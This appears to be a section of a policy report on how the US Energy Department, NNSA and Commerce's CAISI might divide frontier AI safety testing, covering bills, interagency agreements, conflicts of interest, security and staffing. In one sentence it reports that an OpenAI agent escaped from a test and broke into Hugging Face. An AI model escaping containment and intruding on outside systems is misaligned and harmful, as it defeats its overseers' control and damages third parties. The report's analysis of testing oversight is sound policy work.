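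The choice of chemistry and biology is surprising, given how much of DOE's case depends on nuclear secrets. NNSA already had its own project with Anthropic, so it may not have needed NIST for nuclear tests. The agreement also shows that Commerce accepted early that some of its testing would have to be classified.

It is unclear whether the departments still use the agreement. They signed it before President Biden issued NSM-25, his 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, so the memorandum's repeal in June 2026 did not automatically end the agreement. But the leaders who announced it have left office, and neither department appears to have published results from it.

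The TRAINS Taskforce is active. Its members develop tests, assess risks and carry out red teaming together, according to the Department of Energy (DOE). NIST's slides from March 2026 still list DOE and the other founding agencies. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's copy of the DOE announcement. As chair, CAISI can arrange meetings and joint tests, but cannot order NNSA to test a model or the NSA to share a result.

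Congress has considered a more permanent link. In 2023 Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced the TEST AI Act with cosponsors from both parties. The bill would have required NIST to make an agreement with DOE to set up testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems. Some of the testbeds could have been classified. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations* describes a pilot that would develop and refine measurement standards for assessing AI.

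Sen. Luján's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* divided the work sensibly between NIST and DOE. It credits NIST with experience in managing AI risks and DOE with the strongest technical expertise in government. It also calls DOE the only agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI, which was a stronger argument for having DOE build models than for having it test them. The 2023 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

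The newest link between the two agencies came in August 2026, when NIST joined DOE's Genesis Mission through NIST's centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST 2026). The mission uses AI to speed up science. Joining it gives the agencies another reason to work together, but it has little to do with safety and does not set up tests of companies' frontier models.

### How the proposals of 2026 divide the work

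Most of the broader proposals start with Commerce. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST write the safety standards in coordination with other agencies. The standards would cover cyberattacks, loss of control, self-improving systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards. This is much stricter than the Senate bill's requirement to take part in DOE's program.

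Six days later, Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, sent a letter that gives DOE a clearer role. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators want CAISI, DOE and the national laboratories all to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, with qualified private testers adding to that capacity. They also want the administration to give CAISI enough money and technical expertise. Under this plan, NIST would set the standard for a safe model, and DOE would be one of several bodies able to test whether models meet it.

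Senator Todd Young's bill, S. 3952, also builds on CAISI. The bill's table of contents lists a section on the center and another on interagency coordination and AI testbeds. The only heading that names DOE is for a joint testbed with NIST to find and make new materials, not to test AI for safety. The national laboratories could still take part in other testbeds.

In November, Representatives Jacobs and Maloy, the sponsors of the ATOMIC Act, and Representative Don Beyer announced a broader plan, the SAFE AI Act. It would require companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy says the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) names neither DOE nor any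 other lead agency. The sponsors are still writing the text with the committees responsible, so they may not have decided who would lead. They could use the ATOMIC Act's program for nuclear tests and give the rest to someone else.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave testing to private evaluators registered with Commerce. The evaluators would periodically review a company and its models, and the company could pay them if the payment did not affect their independence. The government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on Politico's reporting, concludes that Commerce would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model.

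The article describes no role for DOE. If the final law had none, it would leave a gap, because a registered evaluator without access to Restricted Data could not fully test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Congress could close that gap by having NNSA run those tests and report to Commerce only whether the model exceeded the limit.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and for new language in it on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to the OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Neither request would give DOE a role, though a containment rule could affect how its laboratories test agents.

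### One release, several testers

A hypothetical release shows where these arrangements could conflict under current policy. Suppose a company that cooperates with every agency plans to give a new model to selected banks and utilities on April 1, 2027, and to the public on May 1. Suppose also that NNSA aims to finish testing in 30 days, the target in Biden's repealed memorandum.

| Date | Event |
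|---|---|
| March 2 | The NSA's 30 days begin, and CAISI starts its unclassified tests |
| March 12 | NNSA starts testing, after ten days spent moving the model to a classified system |
| April 1 | The banks and utilities get the model |
| April 11 | NNSA warns the company that the model is too helpful on one weapons subject |
| April 18 | The company finishes a retrained version |
| May 1 | Planned public release |
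| May 18 | The NSA could finish another 30 days of tests, this time on the new version |

By the time NNSA gives its warning, outside users have had the model for ten days. The agencies could have avoided this by preparing the classified system before March 2, but they would have needed to agree on which system to use. A system that holds Restricted Data has to meet DOE's rules, and one that holds NSA intelligence has to meet the intelligence agencies' rules. If no system meets both, the company has to hand over its weights twice.

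The retrained version causes a separate problem. The NSA and CAISI tested the old one, and retraining can change abilities that nobody meant to change. Even if all the agencies start on the same day, one agency's finding can make the others' results out of date. If three testers each have an independent 20% chance of asking for a change, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

About half of all releases would then need some retesting. To avoid waste, testers could rerun only their automated questions on the new version and repeat the full test only if the scores changed noticeably.

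Secrecy makes it hard for the agencies to explain their conclusions to one another. A top secret clearance does not normally let a Commerce employee see Restricted Data, so most of CAISI's staff would need a DOE clearance to read NNSA's full results. Sharing with the NSA is easier because the Atomic Energy Act has special provisions for defense personnel. As a result, CAISI could chair the taskforce but know less than any other member about why NNSA objected.

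The agencies may also want opposite things. NNSA's general warning could lead the company to block a whole area of nuclear engineering. But CISA wants to help utilities, including some that run nuclear power plants, and those utilities might need the model to discuss that engineering to find weaknesses in their own control systems. The company could give them a less restricted version, but it would need to know which questions worried NNSA, and NNSA might be unable to tell it. The dispute would probably go to the White House, because TRAINS has no authority to settle it.

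The company could lawfully release the new version on May 1 whatever the testers thought, and the Senate bill would not change that if the company had cooperated with DOE. If a serious danger emerged after the release, Commerce could impose export controls, and Homeland Security could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act. Each department could impose or lift its restriction independently of the other.

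### Committees that guard their agencies

Congress divides responsibility for AI testing much as the executive branch does. In the Senate, a bill normally goes to the single committee responsible for its main subject. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would create a DOE program but regulates commercial technology, so it went to the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. The Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which approved Manchin's bill in 2024, oversees DOE's civilian laboratories, and the Armed Services Committee oversees NNSA.

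The Commerce Committee, which received the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would be giving a large new program to a department it does not oversee. Its members would lose influence if the bill passed, and the energy committee's members would gain it without having had a say in the text. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and her framework puts NIST in charge of standards. She may think NIST is the best choice, but she also has an institutional reason to prefer it, because her committee oversees it.

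The House is slightly better placed because its science committee oversees both NIST and DOE's civilian research, and has already approved Obernolte's bill on CAISI. The committee also received the ATOMIC Act, although the armed services committee has the main responsibility for NNSA. The House can send one bill to several committees, which brings in more expertise but gives more people a chance to delay it.

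In each chamber of Congress, one appropriations subcommittee funds DOE and another funds NIST. Even if a law required DOE to test models for CAISI, the subcommittee that funds DOE could decline to pay for work it considered Commerce's responsibility. The simplest way to prevent this would be to give CAISI the money and let it pay DOE's laboratories, which already do paid work for other agencies.

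### Choosing a lead agency

Putting DOE in charge would let a company bring a model to one department for nuclear, grid and some biology tests. But DOE would still depend on other testers for most of the rest, and it would have to negotiate with companies that already have agreements with CAISI. As a weapons agency, DOE would probably classify more than it had to, so companies and researchers would learn less from the results.

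A new agency could have a clear mandate and the power to set standards, demand access to models and stop their release. Congress could separate the agency's decisions from the laboratories' work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a useful precedent because it makes its own decisions about reactors but pays DOE's laboratories for much of its research. A new agency would also address the complaint that NIST should not both write standards and check whether companies meet them.

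A new AI agency would take years to work well. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the department opened the following March, but federal auditors kept its integration on their list of high-risk problems for more than a decade. An AI agency could be much smaller and still have trouble hiring, because it would compete with AI companies for a few skilled people. It would also have to borrow nuclear experts from NNSA. No congressional committee would be eager to create the new agency if that meant reducing the role of an agency it already oversees.

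The third arrangement, with CAISI as the hub and DOE as the nuclear specialist, is the best of the three for the next few years. It fits the agencies' existing expertise and builds on TRAINS and the company agreements, which are already in place. A company would submit a model once. CAISI would run the unclassified tests and pass the model to NNSA and the NSA on the same day, with a single deadline and a short extension if the company changed the model. NNSA would decide nuclear findings, so CAISI would not have to understand the secrets behind them. The ATOMIC Act's program could fit into this arrangement with few changes.

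CAISI is too weak to do this now. If a laboratory specialist costs $400,000 a year including overhead, its whole $10 million budget would pay for

$10,000,000 ÷ $400,000 = 25 people

and leave nothing for its own staff. Obernolte's bill would double the budget, which would still be small for a body that is supposed to test every leading company's models. The center also needs a permanent director, staff with DOE clearances, and a law that says who settles disputes between agencies. Until Congress provides these, NNSA should keep its own direct agreements with companies, since a nuclear test that has to go through CAISI could stop whenever CAISI does.

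## Whether the department is independent, secure and staffed enough

The Energy Department has much more money, many more scientists and far better secure facilities than CAISI. But it promotes AI with help from the companies it would test, it has lost secrets before, and the experts it would need for nuclear tests already have other jobs.

### Testing its own partners

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the department leads. The program aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In his order, Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project (White House, 2025). By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

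The department signed its first agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among them, so all five companies with CAISI testing agreements are also Genesis partners. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which usually commit a company to very little, but some partners already had closer ties to the department. FedScoop reported that OpenAI was working across the national laboratories to bring its models into research.

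In October, 11 companies made larger commitments to Genesis, totaling $2.4 billion, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, so the other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged about $700 million combined. By late November the total was $2.5 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). That is more than eight times the $293 million the department offered in its main Genesis grant competition, which required large teams to include a company.

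These figures overstate how much the department depends on AI developers. The companies pledged AI tools and computing credits, which probably cost them less than the stated value. More than half of the total comes from two chipmakers, whose products the department would not test. Close ties to industry are also much older than Genesis. The laboratories designed their supercomputers with AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft and others, and the computer Microsoft built to train ChatGPT drew on lessons from one of them, according to Das (2024), *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy*.

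Still, a laboratory director who hopes for more credits next year has a reason to prefer a mild report on a donor's new model. Even without being told to, testers might interpret an unclear result in the model's favor, or agree to one more round of fixes before writing anything down. There is no public evidence that this has happened in NNSA's tests of Claude, but NNSA keeps the results secret, so outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

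The department's best reply is that NNSA is partly separate from the rest of it. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, runs Genesis. Under the law that created NNSA, its staff answer to the energy secretary through their own administrator, and no other official in the department can give them orders. Gil therefore could not tell NNSA's testers to soften a finding, but the secretary could, and is responsible for both programs.

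NNSA is becoming an AI customer too. It plans to work with the Pentagon to use AI to speed up design, testing and certification, according to Exchange Monitor's *White House announces $5 billion in federal investments to Genesis Mission*. Even so, the separation makes the ATOMIC Act's program, which would belong to NNSA, easier to defend than the Senate bill's, because much of the Senate bill's broader testing would probably have to happen in parts of the department closer to Genesis.

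Moving the work to Commerce would not remove the problem of independence. NIST has also joined Genesis, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports concerns about CAISI's independence from the White House.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The department's critics can cite the precedent of the Atomic Energy Commission, one of its predecessors. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act gave the commission three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

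During the 1960s more and more critics argued that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, the location of plants and the environment were too weak, according to the NRC. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". The following year the commission opened long hearings on the emergency systems meant to keep a reactor core from melting. Experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the standards it had proposed. Much of their research money came from the division developing new reactors.

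That episode is the closest parallel to AI testing. The laboratory scientists understood the danger and eventually described it in public, but doing so meant contradicting the people who paid them. AI testers who worked on classified results could not testify as openly.

By 1974 supporters of nuclear power also wanted the commission split, because a regulator that nobody trusted was bad for the industry. The oil crisis gave Congress another reason to split it, since Congress wanted a single agency to research every source of energy and the commission was mainly interested in nuclear power. The opening section of the law that split the commission, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose*, gives both reasons. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the two new agencies opened the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians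 at the NRC and DOE.

The Department of Energy inherited the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that developed and promoted nuclear technology. Critics can fairly say that a large AI testing program would again combine promotion and oversight in one agency. However, the commission could grant or refuse a reactor license, and neither AI bill would give the department that power over a model. A tester that cannot block a release faces less pressure from companies. That pressure would grow if Congress adopted the licensing plan that the Senate bill would require the department to write.

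In 1974 Congress moved nuclear regulation out of the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, and into a new agency, but most of the scientists stayed where they were. Congress could do the same for AI by having the department's laboratories run the tests and an agency with no stake in Genesis make the decisions.

### How conflict-of-interest rules bind the contractors

Most of the people who would test the models work for contractors. The government owns all 17 national laboratories but directly runs only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos, for example, work for Triad National Security, a company formed by the research organization Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. The department pays the contractor's costs and a fee that depends partly on a yearly rating of the contractor's performance.

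The 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. These centers do long-term work for a sponsoring agency that the agency could not do as well with its own staff or an ordinary contractor. Because they see government plans and companies' secrets, federal purchasing rules hold them to stricter terms than most contractors:

- A center has to act objectively and in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.
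- It generally may not compete with private companies for federal contracts.
- Its operator may not use confidential information for private gain, and may be barred from bidding on work that grows out of its own advice.
- Employees have to stay out of decisions in which they have a personal interest, and outside jobs must not conflict with their laboratory work.

If a Los Alamos scientist who tests AI models owns shares in one of the companies that make them, the laboratory should take the scientist off that company's tests. It can discipline a scientist who hid the shares. A federal employee who tested a company's models while hiding shares in it could be prosecuted, but the main criminal law on financial conflicts does not cover contractors' employees, such as Los Alamos scientists. Congress could extend that law to anyone who tests AI models under a new program.

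The rules are much less useful against the conflict that Genesis creates. They mainly stop a contractor or an employee from profiting at the government's expense, but when OpenAI gives computing credits to a federal program, the department and the laboratories that use them benefit. The department also rates the contractors, so one that wants a good rating has no reason to embarrass a program the energy secretary cares about. It would help to keep testers off Genesis projects, publish every company's contributions to each laboratory, and let a different agency judge the quality of the tests.

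### Separating the standard from the test

Mingyan Liu made a related argument about the National Security Agency in an October 2026 piece for the Federation of American Scientists. The agency's director sets the threshold for the voluntary hacking tests and also decides which models exceed it. Liu objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake.

Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as independent assessors. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. The candidates are a MITRE center that works on national security, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.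 All of them already have secure buildings, technical staff and defense contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

Most of this reasoning also favors DOE's laboratories. They are FFRDCs too, with cleared staff and classified computers. They are also arguably more independent of the National Security Agency than some of Liu's candidates. The agency sponsors the computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be checking its own sponsor's decisions.

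The part about money fits the laboratories less well, because they do paid research with private companies and benefit from Genesis credits. Liu's main argument also counts against the Senate bill, under which the department would both design the standardized tests and run them. By Liu's logic, the laboratories should test models against a standard written by NIST or a new agency. That separation can only be partial for nuclear weapons, because NNSA would have to write the secret questions. But a second weapons laboratory could check the first one's grading, as Los Alamos and Livermore already check each other's work on warheads.

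The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a new federally funded research and development center under Commerce, on the grounds that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that Commerce needs. Commerce has set up such a center before, for cybersecurity. NIST announced plans for it in April 2013 and in September 2014 chose MITRE to run it. A similar center for AI could probably open within two years, but it would still have to borrow NNSA's experts to test models for nuclear risks.

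### A poor record on security

NNSA exists partly because the department failed to keep secrets. In 1999 a congressional committee reported that China had stolen information on American warheads, and investigators found that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had copied weapons codes onto portable tapes. Lee was never convicted of spying and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information. A presidential panel in 1999 called the department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself.

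Congress responded by creating NNSA, which opened in March 2000. Within months, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos, and staff later found them behind a photocopier. In 2014 another panel, set up by Congress, concluded that the reorganization had failed to fix the department's management of its weapons work.

In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. They cut through the fences at night, reached the main storage building, and painted slogans and splashed blood on its outside wall. The department's inspector general found that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months, and that guards had become used to false alarms. Federal officials at the site had thought their job was to watch the contractors without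 interfering.

The activists never got inside the building, but the guards' experience with false alarms is relevant to AI classifiers, which may also produce many false flags for each real one. The confusion over who was in charge reflects a general weakness of contractor-run sites. The security order that the department adopted in August 2026 could make this confusion worse, because it leaves more decisions to officials at each site.

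Reviews by the Government Accountability Office have since found problems with computers and people:

- In 2022 the office reported that NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risks. Three of seven contractors did not think that checking their subcontractors' cybersecurity was part of their job.
- In 2023 it found that the department had still not fully put in place a program to detect insider threats that it had started in 2014.
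- In February 2025 it kept NNSA's management of contracts and large projects on its list of high-risk federal programs. The department first went on that list in 1990.

AI companies may not be more secure than the department. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, but the public did not learn of the breach until a year later. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of security and concluded that nobody could yet reach the highest, which would stop attacks by the most capable foreign governments. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state.

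The government did little to force security improvements. In January 2025 President Biden issued an order calling for better physical, cyber and supply-chain security wherever powerful AI is developed or stored (Federal Register, 2025), but President Trump revoked it six months later.

The comparison depends on which of the department's networks would hold the model. Hackers who attacked the department through widely used software in 2020 reached its business networks, but the department said they did not reach its most sensitive systems. A classified network with no internet connection is probably a safer place for model weights than a company's data center, where the model is used to serve customers. On such a network, the main danger is an insider like Lee copying the files onto removable storage. Disabling the ports for portable drives and requiring two people for every transfer would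 remove much of that risk. The case for copying weights to an ordinary laboratory network is much weaker, because testers could do unclassified work on the company's machines.

### Finding and keeping the testers

Testing an AI model for nuclear risks requires people who understand weapons and people who understand AI, all with the right security clearance. The weapons laboratories have both, but the weapons specialists are busy with warhead programs. The Senate bill allows 90 days to set up the whole program, and a newly hired AI engineer may wait longer than that for a clearance.

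Pay is a bigger problem for the engineers than for the weapons specialists. Weapons designers have few other employers, so they are more likely to stay. The standard federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. The laboratories' contractors don't have to follow that scale, which gives the laboratories an advantage over NIST, but the department reimburses the salaries and would not match the leading AI companies. Those companies can pay an experienced researcher several times as much, largely in shares. Some people are still attracted to the laboratories by the chance to work on secret problems and use rare equipment.

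The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship* (2026) describes a program to train scientists in AI at the laboratories and with companies. The program should eventually give the department more candidates to hire, although students who train at an AI company may well take a job there.

The department has also damaged its reputation for job security. The Associated Press reported that the Trump administration dismissed as many as 350 NNSA employees in February 2025, nearly a fifth of the agency's federal staff. The administration reversed all but 28 dismissals within days, but officials had trouble reaching some of the people they wanted back because the agency had already cut off their work email. The department disputed the Associated Press's figure, saying it had dismissed fewer than 50 people, mostly in administrative jobs.

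That October, during a government shutdown, NNSA sent home about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400. The laboratories' scientists work for contractors, so they were in neither group. But federal employees approve plans, oversee the contractors and settle classification questions. A shutdown during a test could leave nobody available to clear the finished result for release to the company.

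### How many testers the department would need

A program's size depends on how many models it tests and how long each test takes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and their 5.1 versions in September. Three launches in eight months is a pace of four or five a year. Assume that the five companies with CAISI agreements make 20 major launches a year between them, since some are slower than Anthropic, and that each test takes the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for government access. The average number of tests under way is then

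20 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.6

Two teams could handle the average, but companies do not space out their launches for the government's convenience. If launches fall at random and the average number of tests under way is m, the chance that exactly k are under way on a given day is

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With m at 1.6, more than three tests would be under way on about 31 days a year, and more than four on about 10 days. The department would therefore need four teams to meet demand at least 95% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for a week-long automated test, and for the 60 models and updates a year assumed earlier for a waiting rule:

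| Models a year | Days per test | Average tests under way | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 60 | 7 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 60 | 30 | 4.9 | 9 |

Model launches are probably more bunched than random ones would be, because companies respond to their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both released major models in September 2026. Shorter tests for minor updates would help most, since they can cut the number of teams needed from nine to three.

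Suppose that a nuclear team has five weapons specialists, seven AI engineers and three people for security and classification. Four teams come to 60 people. At $400,000 each, including overhead, they would cost

60 × $400,000 = $24 million a year

On average the teams would spend less than half their time testing new launches, which would leave time for retests and for writing new questions. If the department also needed four teams of the same size for each of biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, the total would be 300 people and $120 million. The money would be about 0.3% of the roughly $41 billion for DOE in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but 12 times CAISI's budget.

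Money and headcount are therefore not serious obstacles for a department of this size. Finding 20 weapons specialists and 28 AI engineers who can get clearances is harder. The laboratories could probably supply that many people for the nuclear tests by rotating staff from the warhead programs. The broader program would need 140 AI engineers, and the department would have to hire many of them in fields where other testers are ahead of it.

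### Computing time

Question-and-answer tests need only hours on one of the department's exascale machines. Tests of AI agents can use far more. An agent that spends days trying to break into a simulated power plant might use 10 million tokens on one attempt. For a model with one trillion parameters and 1,000 tasks with 10 attempts each, the calculation is

1,000 × 10 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 operations

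which would take an exascale machine working at 40% of full speed almost six days. Twenty models a year would take about 116 days, or nearly a third of its time. That is probably too high, because these machines do the less precise arithmetic that AI uses much faster than their official speed suggests. But an agent program on this scale could still displace a noticeable amount of other work.

That work is mostly science on Frontier and Aurora, the department's two exascale machines for open research. El Capitan, the exascale machine at Livermore, mainly simulates nuclear weapons. Scientists already have reason to worry about their share of the department's resources. Interviewed for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. A testing program with no money of its own would add to the competition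 for resources.

The department could avoid some of it by running unclassified agent tests on commercial computers. It already has computing credits from Genesis partners, but using OpenAI's credits to test an OpenAI model would let the company help pay for its own examination. Congress could give the program a separate computing budget for a small fraction of what the companies have pledged.
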